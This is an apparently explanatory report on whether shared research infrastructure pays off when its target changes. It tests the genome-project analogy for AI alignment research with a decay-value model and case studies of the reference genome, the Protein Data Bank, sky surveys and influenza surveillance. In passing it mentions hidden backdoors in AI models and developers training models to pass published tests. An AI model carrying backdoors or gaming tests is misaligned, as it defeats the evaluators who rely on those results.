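# Does shared research infrastructure pay off when the thing studied keeps changing? Stationary and moving targets, and what they imply for AI alignment

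## The objection that AI systems do not hold still

Shared research infrastructure is equipment, data, software or a service that many research groups use and that few of them could pay for alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the particle-physics laboratory CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion reactor ITER as cases in which countries pooled money for costly, specialised installations, and discusses proposals for a similar "CERN for AI". Infrastructure can also be a public database of protein structures, a software library, an agreed way of scoring results, or a network of laboratories that repeats one measurement every week and publishes the series. Such things tend to cost a lot to set up and little to share, so governments and foundations usually fund them.

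AI alignment means ensuring that AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, which is roughly how *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines it. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, divides the problem into a technical question, how to encode human values in a system, and a normative question about the values themselves. Shared infrastructure is mostly relevant to the technical question. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers (the weights) that a training process adjusts. Nobody writes down in advance how such a network will reach its answers, so researchers have to study it. In interpretability they look inside the network for the processes that produce its behaviour, and in evaluation they give it tests and record what it does. In both cases the AI model is the target, which here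 means the object under study, whether a genome, a computer network or an AI model, and not the human values an AI ought to follow.

Several writers hold up the Human Genome Project, the thirteen-year international effort begun in 1990 to map human DNA, as a pattern for this work. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy research organisation, made the most direct case in testimony to a US House of Representatives committee in April 2025. He asked for a "Human Genome Project" for AI interpretability, a comparably ambitious effort to work out systematically how today's AI models process information (Fist, 2025). He argued that private companies put commercial applications ahead of such research, although it could help to detect hidden backdoors in a model and make models reliable enough for military use. He suggested funding it through prize competitions and advance purchase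 commitments. A project on that scale takes years, and by its end the models of April 2025 would probably no longer be the ones people worried about.

In the Institute for Progress essay *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne draw a different lesson from the Genome Project. They credit its success to its organisation as a consortium with clear milestones and industrial-scale sequencers that released its results to the whole field. They propose a similar five-year, $150 million programme to publish the complete wiring diagrams (connectomes) of five small-mammal brains, in the hope that the circuits behind social behaviour in mammals will guide the design of the reward signals that train AI systems. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault and colleagues (2024) likewise recommend a national laboratory, focused research organisation or similar body for the parts of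 their programme that build tools and data. A prairie vole's wiring plan will be much the same in twenty years, so the objection that the target keeps changing does not apply to the brain mapping itself. It is more doubtful whether what holds for voles will help with AI models.

Advocates concede that the comparison with the Human Genome Project is imperfect. Lilian Coral, who wants a genome-style effort for public-interest AI generally, grants in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that AI has no "neat endpoint" at which anyone could call the project complete. Fist, Burga and Hwang, in *Preparing for Launch*, cite the Genome Project as a model of "selective acceleration" but add that general-purpose AI is a different kind of technology. The objection below takes these concessions further. It is a reconstruction, not the argument of any single author.

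1. The Genome Project and efforts like it paid off because their targets held still. One measurement of a sequence or a structure served researchers for decades.
2. AI systems do not hold still. Developers replace their models every few months, and the new ones differ from the old in what they can do and perhaps in how they do it.
3. A finding about one model therefore loses most of its usefulness before the infrastructure that produced it has repaid its cost.
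4. So the success of genomics gives no reason to expect that shared infrastructure for alignment will pay.

The objection depends mostly on the inference from models being replaced to findings losing their usefulness. Replacing a model makes a finding useless only if the finding doesn't carry over to the next model and repeating the work there is expensive. Neither follows from the fact that models change. Even if the objection succeeds, it only removes the support of the genome analogy, and the infrastructure might still be worthwhile for other reasons.

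### What it means for a target to move

A target is stationary if its relevant properties stay the same long enough for one measurement to be useful for decades. It is moving if those properties change while the infrastructure built to study it is still in use. Whether a change is relevant depends on what the measurement is used for. Human DNA mutates in every generation, but too slowly to matter for medical uses of a reference sequence, so the genome counts as stationary.

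Whether an AI system holds still also depends on whether one means a single model or a class of models. Anyone who keeps a copy of a model's weights can repeat every measurement on it exactly, because the file never changes. In that sense an AI model is more stable than any genome. But people seldom care about one particular file. They care about "the AI systems now in use" or "the most capable model", and those phrases refer to different models each year. Fist told the committee that, according to analysis from American AI developers, AI models' success rate at "capture the flag" tasks, which involve finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, rose from 5 percent in 2023 to over 30 percent in 2024. The 2023 figure is still true of the 2023 models, but within a year it was out of date as a description of what AI could do to a computer network.

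(Even the file stays put only if somebody has it. A company that offers a model solely through its own website can alter or withdraw it, and then outsiders have nothing left to measure again.)

A target can change in three ways, each with different consequences for infrastructure. Drift is gradual change that happens independently of research or countermeasures, as when a virus accumulates mutations or the traffic on a network grows. Old results then apply less and less. Replacement happens when a new object takes the place of the old one. In AI, this is typically a new model generation, meaning a newly trained model rather than a small update of the same one. A result may hold perfectly until the replacement and then hold only partly or not at all. Reaction is change that happens because people study the target or try to counter it.

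The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the fullest account of reaction, though he was writing about human beings. His British Academy lecture *Kinds of People: Moving Targets* (Hacking 2007) examined what happens when psychiatry and the other human sciences sort people into kinds. Researchers think of a kind of person as a definite class with definite properties, and think that learning more about those properties gives them more power to help or control the people in it. Hacking replied that the investigations "interact with the targets themselves, and change them", so the people are no longer quite the same kind of people as before. He called this the looping effect.

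His easy example was multiple personality. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared, and a few psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis. More and more unhappy people then showed the expected symptoms, and later more bizarre ones. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the mean was seventeen. The higher numbers became part of the standard description of the disorder, and therapists began drawing out more personalities as part of the treatment. When psychiatrists settled on early sexual abuse as the cause, patients retrieved memories of it. Later the condition was renamed Dissociative Identity Disorder, and patients stopped showing a set of separate personalities as doctors stopped expecting one. An accurate survey of patients from the early 1970s would have been a poor guide to those of the 1980s, partly because of the diagnosis itself.

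Hacking held that a label has no effect by itself. The effect comes through five things that act on one another: the classification, the people classified, the institutions (clinics, professional societies, television talk shows), the current knowledge, and the experts who produce it. This makes his account easier to apply to software than it first appears, because an AI model can change as a result of a test without knowing about it. A developer who reads the published test can train the next model to pass it, much as someone who writes a malicious program can rewrite it once a detector recognises the old form. This extension is not Hacking's, and it leaves out something that mattered to him, since the patients he wrote about came to experience themselves in the terms of the diagnosis.

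By the time of the lecture, he had also given up the idea that "interactive kinds" form a distinct class of things. On that view, reaction can happen to a target but does not define a type of target, so the same target can drift and react at once.

Another of Hacking's cases shows how a change in measurement can look like a change in the thing measured. An early survey in Camberwell, in London, put autism at 4.5 children per ten thousand, and by 2006 writers were citing rates ten times as high. Hacking thought there were doubtless many reasons, and he named two that concern how cases were counted. Schools and health services had learned to notice the symptoms, and the criteria had widened from a core set to a spectrum. Anyone who claims that a target is moving first has to rule out a change in measurement, which is possible only if somebody has kept the method the same.

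### Four kinds of infrastructure

The precedents and the proposals mix several products that age at different speeds.

- A fixed record stores measurements of the target as it was at one time. Maps and labelled datasets are fixed records. So are the entries of the Protein Data Bank, the open repository of molecular structures that underpinned the protein-predicting AI system AlphaFold, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method*.
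- A tool is infrastructure that researchers can point at new versions of the target, such as a DNA sequencer or an analysis library. The National Deep Inference Fabric, for which Bau, in *AI Action Plan RFI*, requests sustained public funding, is a tool in this sense: it opens the internal computations of AI models to researchers without handing out copies of the weights.
- A standard is a shared format, identifier or scoring method that lets people combine and compare separate results. The protein-prediction contest CASP, which Renaissance Philanthropy dates to 1994, scores every entrant on newly solved structures that are not yet public.
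- A monitoring service measures the target again and again and publishes the series, as public-health agencies do with influenza.

The objection is strongest against fixed records, which are useful for little except history once the target has changed. It hardly applies to monitoring services, which exist because targets change. For a tool, the strength of the objection depends on the re-targeting cost, meaning the money and work needed to make existing infrastructure work on a new version of its target. A standard remains useful for as long as the thing it scores matters.

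The strength of the analogy therefore depends on which product an advocate has in mind. Fist and colleagues describe the Genome Project as a decision to speed up "universal tooling and infrastructure for gene sequencing", and a sequencer works equally well on the next genome. The brain-mapping proposal relies on the same feature. Marblestone and Payne write that a connectome once projected to cost a billion dollars could soon cost nearer $30 million, and that the second and third would be cheaper still because the same robotic line can image them. These are forecasts by people with a stake in the answer. One helped found the organisation that pioneered the type of institute they want Congress to fund, and the other runs such an institute, which is developing the imaging technology.

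A result can also outlast its target if it describes an invariant, a regularity that researchers have shown to hold across many versions of a changing target. Holloway's *Interpretability of Neural Networks* describes a candidate from image-recognition systems. Researchers found units that respond to curves in four different networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResnetV2-50) and conjectured that networks of different design will develop the same features if they learn from the same data. Four image networks from one period of research, all trained on the same data, are weak evidence for a general claim about AI models, but they show what an invariant would look like. If interpretability researchers find many invariants, a finding about one model may still hold for later ones.

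### What a result is worth when its target moves

How much does movement cost? The following model is this reference's own, a crude one, meant to show which quantities matter.

Suppose that a research result yields a benefit *b* per year when it is fully current. Its usefulness declines at a yearly rate δ, the obsolescence rate, so that after *t* years it yields b·e^(−δt). A half-life of *h* years means δ = ln 2 / h. People value later benefits less than earlier ones, at a discount rate *r*, and they begin to use the result only after a lag of *L* years. The benefit at time *t* is then worth b·e^(−(r+δ)t) today, and adding up all such benefits from year *L* onward gives

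value = b·e^(−(r+δ)L) / (r+δ).

With a discount rate of 5 percent and no lag, a result about a stationary target (δ = 0) is worth 20b, or twenty years' worth of benefit. If the half-life is one year, δ is 0.69 and the value drops to 1.35b. A two-year lag cuts the stationary target's value by a tenth, to 18.1b, but cuts the moving target's value by more than three quarters, to 0.30b, because that target keeps changing before the result is first used.

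| Half-life of the result | δ | Value, no lag | Value, two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay (stationary) | 0 | 20b | 18.1b |
| 10 years | 0.07 | 8.4b | 6.6b |
| 2.8 years | 0.25 | 3.3b | 1.8b |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 1.35b | 0.30b |

The discount rate, which economists dispute, hardly matters once decay is fast. At a rate of 2 percent instead of 5, the stationary result is worth 50b and the one with a one-year half-life is worth 1.40b.

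The row for 0.25 is based on an empirical estimate. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, treated a patent as a stream of revenue that shrinks at a constant rate, and reasoned that its owner will pay the annual renewal fee only while the year's revenue covers it. From the shares of patents that owners in four European countries renewed in the 1930s, they estimated a decay rate of 0.25 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.36. Earlier economists had commonly assumed 0.04 to 0.07. A more flexible curve gave almost the same results as the exponential one, which lends some support to the formula above. In the working-paper version, *The Rate of Obsolescence Of Knowledge, Research Gestation Lags* (1984), they also found that once they allowed for obsolescence and lags, the private excess return to research in the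 early 1960s was close to zero.

Their figure does not transfer directly to public infrastructure. Part of the decline in a patent's revenue comes from rivals learning and using the idea, which hurts the owner but benefits everyone else. Only the part that comes from newer inventions displacing the old one resembles δ as defined here, so 0.25 is probably too high for public research of the same sort. No comparable estimate exists for findings about particular AI models, and a one-year half-life is an assumption chosen to take the objection seriously.

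The lag may be longer than two years. AI companies project that it could take 5 to 10 years to understand model internals reliably, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. With a lag of five years, the result with a one-year half-life is worth 0.03b, compared with 15.6b for the stationary one. This is a harsh reading, because the projection is for the whole field to mature, and partial results come into use earlier.

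So far the model favours the objection, but it assumes that everyone watches the result decay and does nothing. Suppose instead that by paying *u* a year somebody can keep the result fully current, re-running the measurement or adapting the tool whenever the target changes. The net benefit is then b − u every year, for ever, and its value is (b − u)/r. Letting the result lapse yields b/(r+δ). Upkeep is the better choice when

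u < bδ/(r+δ),

which for the one-year half-life comes to 0.93b. Upkeep can thus consume up to 93 percent of the yearly benefit and still beat neglect. At u = 0.3b the value is 14b, about ten times the 1.35b of the result left to decay and 70 percent of what a stationary target would give. The threshold also rises with δ: the faster a result decays, the larger the share of its benefit that is worth spending to keep it fresh.

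This does not make fast-moving targets good investments. When a target changes more often, the tools for studying it need adapting more often, so *u* will probably rise with δ. If a tool needs adapting to two new model generations a year, and each adaptation costs 0.15b, *u* = 0.3b. At six generations a year and the same cost per adaptation, *u* = 0.9b, and the value of the whole undertaking falls to 2b.

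These estimates rest on several simplifying assumptions. The benefit *b* is constant, whereas a result about AI might be worth far more in one critical year than in the ten that follow. The upkeep case has no lag. If payments of 0.3b start at once and benefits only after two years, 14b becomes 12.1b. Upkeep is also assumed to continue forever, though funding rarely does. Ten years of it yield 5.5b, plus a little as the result decays afterwards. The estimates also omit the cost of building the infrastructure, which can change whether it is worthwhile. A facility that costs 10b to build is worth building if it yields 14b, but not if it yields 1.35b. The decay rate δ is constant too, which suits drift. It also suits replacement if new models arrive at random at an average rate of δ a year and each wipes out the old result, because the expected value is still b/(r+δ). It does not suit reaction,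 where heavier use of the infrastructure makes the target move faster.

None of these refinements settles the matter, because the answer depends on how large re-targeting costs are relative to the yearly benefit, and no formula supplies that ratio. If the costs are a few tenths of the benefit, infrastructure for a moving target keeps most of the value it would have for a stationary one. If they are near nine tenths, the objection is right for practical purposes. The size of these costs depends on the field, and some fields have been paying them for decades.

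## The genome, protein structures and the sky

Much of the return from recording the human genome, the proteins in the Protein Data Bank and the night sky may have come from machines, software and file formats that would also have worked on a changing target. So even if none of the three changed, that may not be why the projects paid off.

### The human genome

The Human Genome Project produced a single reference sequence of about three billion chemical letters (base pairs) to represent the DNA of the whole species. Its laboratories grew long pieces of human DNA inside bacteria, sequenced the pieces and used maps of the chromosomes to put them in order. Geneticists now report a mutation as a difference between a patient's DNA and the reference at a given position. The cheaper sequencing machines also depend on the reference, because they read DNA in short fragments that software places by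 matching them against it.

In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere (T2T) Consortium published the first gapless human genome sequence in *The complete sequence of a human genome*. Every earlier version of the reference, starting with the first release in 2000, had left out about 8 percent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches where a short piece of sequence fits equally well in many places. Even GRCh38, which the Genome Reference Consortium released in 2013 and most laboratories adopted, still had hundreds of gaps and errors, according to *Characterization of large-scale genomic differences in the first complete human genome*.

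The T2T sequence covers every chromosome except Y. It adds nearly 200 million base pairs to the older reference, including 1,956 predicted genes, 99 of which the consortium expects to code for proteins. Human DNA had not changed since the older reference was made, so the gains came from better instruments. According to *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, the advance depended mainly on two long-read technologies. One reads about 20,000 base pairs at a time with more than 99.9 percent accuracy, and the other reads from 100,000 to over a million with about 98 percent. The consortium also chose an easy subject, a cell line from an abnormal pregnancy whose two copies of each chromosome are nearly identical, so it did not have to tell them apart.

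Researchers kept using the old reference sequence, GRCh38, after a better one became available. In *An Icelandic pangenome reference*, geneticists worked with 698 assembled genome copies from 361 Icelanders but still started from GRCh38, adding the larger differences they found in the T2T sequence and in 94 assemblies from people of varied ancestry. One likely reason GRCh38 has lasted is that researchers have attached so much information on genes and their regulation to its positions over the years. The fixed record had become a standard coordinate system, which people kept using even after they knew where its sequence was wrong.

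People's genomes also differ, so a single sequence is a sample of one. A pangenome is a reference that combines many people's genomes. *HPRC2* describes the second release of the Human Pangenome Reference Consortium, which contains 460 haplotypes (a haplotype is the set of DNA that a person inherits from one parent). The consortium picked its donors with an algorithm that favoured coverage of common variants, and by its own comparison the set captures over 99 percent of the common variation in All of Us, a large American health study. Each person's genome still has more than 100,000 variants that the existing references do not describe compactly. But this variation is mostly between people rather than over time, so a reference that covers it should stay useful.

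The best-known estimate of the project's economic return comes from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation in Ohio. Battelle (2011) credited the sequencing projects and related research and industry with $796 billion of economic output between 1988 and 2010. The federal government had invested $3.8 billion, or $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars, so the return came to $141 for each dollar invested. Battelle used an input-output model, which starts with spending by laboratories and companies and adds the further spending by their suppliers and employees. Battelle's *Impact of Genomics on the US Economy* (2013) raised the total to $965 billion through 2012.

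Drake's *What is the Human Genome Worth?*, published by *Nature*, reported that economists were sceptical. Bruce Weinberg of Ohio State University called the work conventional and reasonably done for what it was, but at odds with economic logic. It counts the salaries of the people who sequenced the genome as part of the return, although they are a cost, so a project that discovered nothing would still show a return as long as it paid its staff. The report's co-author Martin Grueber defended the model as the best way to get a big-picture sense of the effects, but granted that his team had not considered what else the money could have done. The foundation of Life Technologies, a biotechnology company, sponsored the report. *Genomics Investment Boosts US Economy* (The Scientist, 2013) reported that analysts also criticised the 2013 update for ignoring other sources of investment in genomics,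 and that some thought effects on human health would be the better test.

None of the critics Drake spoke to doubted that the project was valuable, but Weinberg argued that nobody could yet put a dollar figure on it. Battelle's totals also combine the sequence, the machines and the industry that grew up around both, so they cannot show how much of the return depended on the genome not changing.

A more modest but sounder figure comes from the T2T Consortium's comparison of its complete sequence with the existing reference, which already covered about 92 percent of the genome. This figure measures how well the reference lasted, not its economic return.

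The Scientist's *Billion Dollar Babies of the Human Genome* quotes Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, on a 15,000-fold drop in the cost of DNA sequencing. Collins had led the American side of the Human Genome Project, and a comparison of prices can't establish how much of the drop the project caused, since competing manufacturers would presumably have cut costs anyway. But a cheap sequencer works as well on a virus that mutates every season as on a human chromosome.

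### The Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Structural biologists work out these structures and, since 1971, have deposited them in the Protein Data Bank, at first voluntarily and later because journals required it for publication. Berman and Burley, two of the archive's leaders, recount its history in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*. The archive held 10,000 structures by 1999, 100,000 by 2014 and more than 230,000 by early 2025.

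The archive's most famous use is in training Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained the second version on structures that the archive had released by 30 April 2018, and entered it in the 2020 CASP contest. Its median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best entrant's was 2.8 ångströms.

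Entries from before 2000 made up less than a tenth of what AlphaFold could learn from, because the archive grew so fast afterwards. The training did not give them less weight for being old. The team grouped protein chains with similar sequences and drew training examples in inverse proportion to the size of each group, so an old structure with few relatives carried more weight than a recent one with hundreds. If structures had lost their usefulness at the rate Pakes and Schankerman estimated for patents, 0.25 a year, one from 1988 would have kept less than a thousandth of its value by 2018. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* lists a January 2023 copy of the archive as training data for the next version.

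AlphaFold also needed databases of protein sequences from outside the archive. For each protein, it searches them for related sequences from other organisms and lines these up, because positions that mutate together across species tend to lie close together in the folded chain. One database covers about 2.2 billion sequences, including catalogues from soil and sea life. When Jumper and colleagues removed the two databases richest in such environmental DNA, mean accuracy fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, though removing either one alone lowered it by less than a point. The archive's best-known benefit therefore depended partly on a tool, mass sequencing.

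Drugs are a better guide to the archive's use than downloads. Westbrook and Burley searched the archive for the protein targets of the 171 small-molecule drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2010 to 2018, and found structures for about 88 percent of those targets. The presence of a structure doesn't prove that a drug's developers needed it, but developers used structure-guided methods for more than 70 percent of the drugs.

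A single entry can mislead, however, because experiments tend to capture a protein in its most stable shape, and many proteins change shape as they work. A few switch to a different fold. In *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, Lee and Porter (2026) describe RfaH, a protein that regulates how genes are read. One end refolds from helices into flat sheets when RfaH binds to the cell's gene-reading machinery and a particular stretch of DNA. They think perhaps 4 to 5 percent of proteins switch folds.

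The gap carries over to AlphaFold. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, generated more than 280,000 models with several versions of the program. AlphaFold found the alternative shape for 35 percent of the 92 proteins whose second shape was probably in its training data. It succeeded in one of seven cases outside that data, which is too few to say much. The team concluded that some of the successes came from memorised structures. Wayment-Steele and colleagues disagree, arguing that AlphaFold can infer alternative shapes from the evolutionary patterns in sequences. Lee and Porter reject this, but both worked on the 2024 study, so their review is not independent. In a separate test, Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold's design on data without the alternative shapes. The retrained model predicted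 57 percent of them but had systematic difficulty with large changes of shape.

The old entries are still valid. RfaH switches back and forth between the same two shapes, so an archive that has only one of them needs just one more experiment to complete its record of the protein permanently.

The archive's file format became outdated before its contents did. The format of 1976 followed the layout of 80-column punch cards, which limited the number of atoms that one file could describe. As laboratories solved larger structures, some no longer fit in one file. In the 1990s a working group designed a replacement without this limit, and the archive made it the master format in 2014. A related format now also carries computed models, including those in the AlphaFold database, which holds over 214 million predictions according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. So the archive had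 to adapt its infrastructure even though its target was stationary, because methods of measurement improved.

Berman and Burley itemise what the archive's American branch, RCSB PDB, spent in 2023.

| Task | US federal budget, 2023 | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and archiving new entries | $2.8 million | about $420 per new structure |
| Preserving the existing archive | $2.2 million | about $10 per structure per year |
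| Distributing the data | $2.5 million | about 30 cents per visitor |

The yearly budget totals $7.5 million. Berman and Burley estimate that replacing the 214,070 structures the branch looked after that year would cost about $21 billion, assuming an average of $100,000 each. The budget is about 1/2,800 of that replacement cost, and the part spent on preservation is about 1/10,000. Partner organisations in Europe and Asia process most of the new deposits and have their own budgets, so the worldwide cost is higher.

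The $100,000 is a rough guess. RCSB PDB (2016) gave a range from $50,000 to more than $250,000 per structure, and at the low end the archive would cost about $11 billion to replace. Replacement cost is a poor measure of what the archive is worth, because nobody would choose to redo every entry and laboratories can now solve some small proteins in days or weeks instead of years. It is more useful for estimating how much money is saved because protein structures don't change. Suppose that they went out of date with a half-life of ten years. To keep the collection current, laboratories would have to redo about 7 percent of it a year, which would cost about $1.5 billion, nearly 200 times what RCSB PDB spent. The actual cost would probably be lower, since researchers already use earlier structures or computed models to solve more than 90 percent of new crystal structures, and last year's version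 of a protein would be a good starting point for this year's. Even at a tenth of the price, upkeep would cost about $150 million a year.

The US government has funded the archive's upkeep without interruption since 1971 and renewed the grant in early 2024 for another five years, according to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*.

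### The night sky

Most of what a telescope records barely changes in a human lifetime, so astronomers can go back to old surveys with new questions. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey began regular observations in 2000 with a 2.5-metre telescope in New Mexico. It has photographed about a third of the sky in five colours, taken the spectra of millions of stars and galaxies, and published the results in releases that anyone can search. In 2007 the Galaxy Zoo project asked online volunteers to sort nearly 900,000 galaxies in Sloan images by shape. By the survey's own tally, more than ten thousand refereed papers have used its data, though a paper that uses a single Sloan number counts the same as one built entirely on Sloan data.

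Some things in the sky do change, and old data then become useful for comparison. In 2015 Stephanie LaMassa and colleagues reported that a quasar, the bright core of a galaxy where gas falls into a black hole, had faded between Sloan spectra taken in 2000 and 2010. The earlier spectrum became more useful because the quasar had changed, and because the later one was made with a similar enough method to compare with it.

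The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, makes such comparisons routine. Its planned ten-year survey will photograph each part of the southern sky about 800 times. Software subtracts a reference image from every new exposure and sends out an alert for whatever remains, which may be an exploding star, an asteroid or a star of varying brightness. The designers expect up to ten million alerts a night. Rubin is a monitoring service in the sense used above, but it also relies on a fixed record, the reference image. Combining the repeated exposures will also produce a much deeper picture of the objects that do not change.

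Both surveys use the FITS file format, which astronomers have used to exchange images since around 1980, before either survey began. It works equally well for a galaxy that looks the same every night and for a supernova that fades in weeks.

### Which returns depended on stillness

Of the three cases, the protein archive supports the objection best. AlphaFold could learn from 47 years of deposits as if laboratories had made them all at once, and no funder has ever paid for as much upkeep as changing proteins would have required. The genome supports it less well because, although the sequence has lasted, the cheap sequencing that arrived along the way may have been worth as much. Rubin is a poor example because its purpose is largely to detect changes in the sky.

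The old measurements kept their value because their targets held still, so the first premise of the objection is right to that extent. But stillness does not account for the whole benefit. Sequencers, shared file formats, image subtraction and CASP's blind tests would all work on a moving target. Nobody has measured how much of the benefit came from the records and how much from these other products, and the two may not separate cleanly. AlphaFold needed both the structures and the sequence databases, and a short-read sequencer is much less useful without a reference genome to match its fragments against. The tools in these fields always had durable records to draw on, so their success does not show how useful such tools would be where every record soon goes out of date.

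## Influenza surveillance

Influenza laboratories use the same kinds of sequencing machine as human geneticists, but a virus they sequence this winter may be a poor guide to the one circulating three winters later. No influenza sequence can serve as a reference for decades the way the human reference genome does. *Strengthening influenza surveillance capacity in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* estimates that about a billion people catch influenza each year, of whom 3 to 5 million fall severely ill and 290,000 to 650,000 die.

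### Why the virus changes

Influenza viruses make errors when they copy their genes, and some of these errors alter haemagglutinin, the surface protein that antibodies mainly attack. If the change falls where an antibody would attach, the virus can infect people who were immune to its parent. Virologists call this process antigenic drift. It evades immunity from vaccination as well as from past infection, according to *Reverse Genetics Approaches for the Development of Influenza Vaccines*.

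Despite its name, antigenic drift is only partly drift in the sense used in this report. The copying errors would happen anyway, but people's immunity determines which of them spread, so that part is reaction. The virus has no intent, unlike attackers who rewrite their software to evade a detector. Even so, a good vaccine could cause the strain it protects against to be replaced sooner, so better surveillance could make the target change faster. This effect is likely to be small, because infection probably accounts for most of the immune pressure, given the number of infections each year.

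Two subtypes of influenza A (H3N2 and H1N1) and influenza B now circulate in people. *Integrating influenza antigenic dynamics with molecular evolution* found that H3N2 changed much faster than the others in the decades up to 2011.

### From a swab to a vaccine

International surveillance began in 1947, when the committee setting up the World Health Organization (WHO) started an influenza programme. A large outbreak in Europe had raised the question of which viruses a vaccine should contain. A standing network, now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), followed in 1952, according to *Reflections on The Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System*.

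More than 130 national influenza centres in over 100 countries test samples from patients and report what they find. They send a representative selection of viruses to seven larger laboratories, the WHO collaborating centres, which WHO lists in Australia, China, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The collaborating centres sequence the viruses' genes to see how the viruses are related. To find out whether existing immunity would still work, they also run the haemagglutination inhibition test. A laboratory infects a ferret with a known strain and collects its blood serum, which contains antibodies against that strain. Influenza viruses make red blood cells clump together, and antibodies that bind to the virus prevent the clumping. Technicians mix a new virus with weaker and weaker dilutions of the serum and record the weakest one that still prevents clumping. If that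 is one part in 320, the titre is 320. A low titre against the new virus means antibodies against the known strain bind to it poorly.

Laboratory ferrets have usually been exposed to only one strain, whereas people have a long history of infections and vaccinations. The centres therefore also test blood from vaccinated people. For the February 2026 decision, WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) drew on 15 sets of these samples, from children, adults and older people. It also drew on University of Cambridge maps of the test results, forecasts of which variants would spread, and confidential estimates of how well the last vaccine had worked.

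Experts meet twice a year to weigh all this, in February for the northern hemisphere and in September for the southern, and recommend a strain of each kind of virus for the vaccine. National regulators usually follow their recommendations. In February 2026, about 50 scientists met for a week in Istanbul, according to NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026).

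According to *Improving the representativeness of influenza viruses*, WHO has to choose vaccine strains at least six months before the season starts, to leave time for preparing the vaccine viruses and getting regulatory approval. For many vaccines, laboratories first combine the chosen strain with a fast-growing virus, and manufacturers then grow the result in hens' eggs or in cells. Growing the virus in eggs can also change it. All the available egg-grown samples of a newly spreading influenza B variant had acquired mutations that changed haemagglutinin, and antibodies against them recognised the circulating viruses less well than antibodies against the cell-grown version did. WHO therefore recommended different B strains for egg-based and other vaccines in 2026–27.

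### How the virus outran the 2025–26 vaccine

On 28 February 2025 WHO chose the vaccine strains for the 2025–26 northern winter. It kept the H1N1 and B strains from the previous northern vaccine and replaced the H3N2 strain. The evidence supported the choice. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) reports that ferret antibodies against the new H3N2 strain recognised most of the H3N2 viruses then circulating.

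A markedly different H3N2 variant, subclade K, appeared in August and spread rapidly around the world, according to Insider.gr's *Νέες συστάσεις ΠΟΥ για την σύνθεση του εμβολίου γρίπης*, a Greek account of WHO's later announcement. On 26 September WHO recommended a newer H3N2 strain for the southern hemisphere's 2026 vaccine, but it was too late to change the northern hemisphere's. By December, when influenza detections peaked, subclade K was the dominant H3N2 variant in many countries.

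Laboratory results that WHO published in February 2026 show how much the virus had changed. The table gives the titres of three ferret sera against six subclade K viruses collected in December 2025.

| Serum raised against | Strain recommended for | Titre against that strain | Titres against six K viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/Croatia/10136RV/2023 | Northern winter 2025–26 | 320 | Below 40 for five, 40 for one |
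| A/Sydney/1359/2024 | Southern winter 2026 | 320 | 80 to 160 |
| A/Darwin/1415/2025 | Northern winter 2026–27 | 640 | 320 to 1,280 |

The strain chosen in September would have matched better than the one chosen in February, but not as well as the one chosen the following February.

Vaccine effectiveness measures how much less often vaccinated people need medical care for influenza than unvaccinated people do. The figures below come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Those up to 2021–22 are from its *Past Seasons' Vaccine Effectiveness Estimates* and an earlier CDC table. A CDC official presented the most recent ones, which Stieber (2026) reported in *Influenza vaccine effectiveness lower in recent months*.

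| Season | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 10% |
| 2010–11 | 60% |
| 2014–15 | 19% |
| 2018–19 | 29% |
| 2021–22 | 35% |
| 2024–25 | 56% |
| 2025–26 (interim) | 22–34% in adults, 14–48% in children |

Vaccine effectiveness averaged 43 percent across the twelve seasons from 2009–10 to 2021–22 that have an estimate. The lowest of the twelve, 2014–15, is the standard example of a mismatch, because most circulating H3N2 viruses had drifted from the vaccine strain. The 2004–05 figure is unreliable, since it comes from 762 patients in one state and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −36 to 40.

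Subclade K may not explain the whole drop in vaccine effectiveness in 2025–26. The timing and the ferret tests point to it, but vaccines tend to work less well against H3N2 even in ordinary years, and 2025–26 was an H3N2 year. In 2024–25, when H3N2 and H1N1 were about equally common in North America, interim estimates of effectiveness in adults were 36 to 54 percent against outpatient visits and 41 to 55 percent against hospital admission, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu shot effectiveness this season*.

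Even the mismatched vaccine gave some protection, so an out-of-date measurement here loses only part of its value. CDC's estimates compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated people, so they don't show how much of the protection comes from updating the strains. Measuring that would require comparing people who received the current vaccine with people who received an old one in the same winter.

### A regularity in the changes

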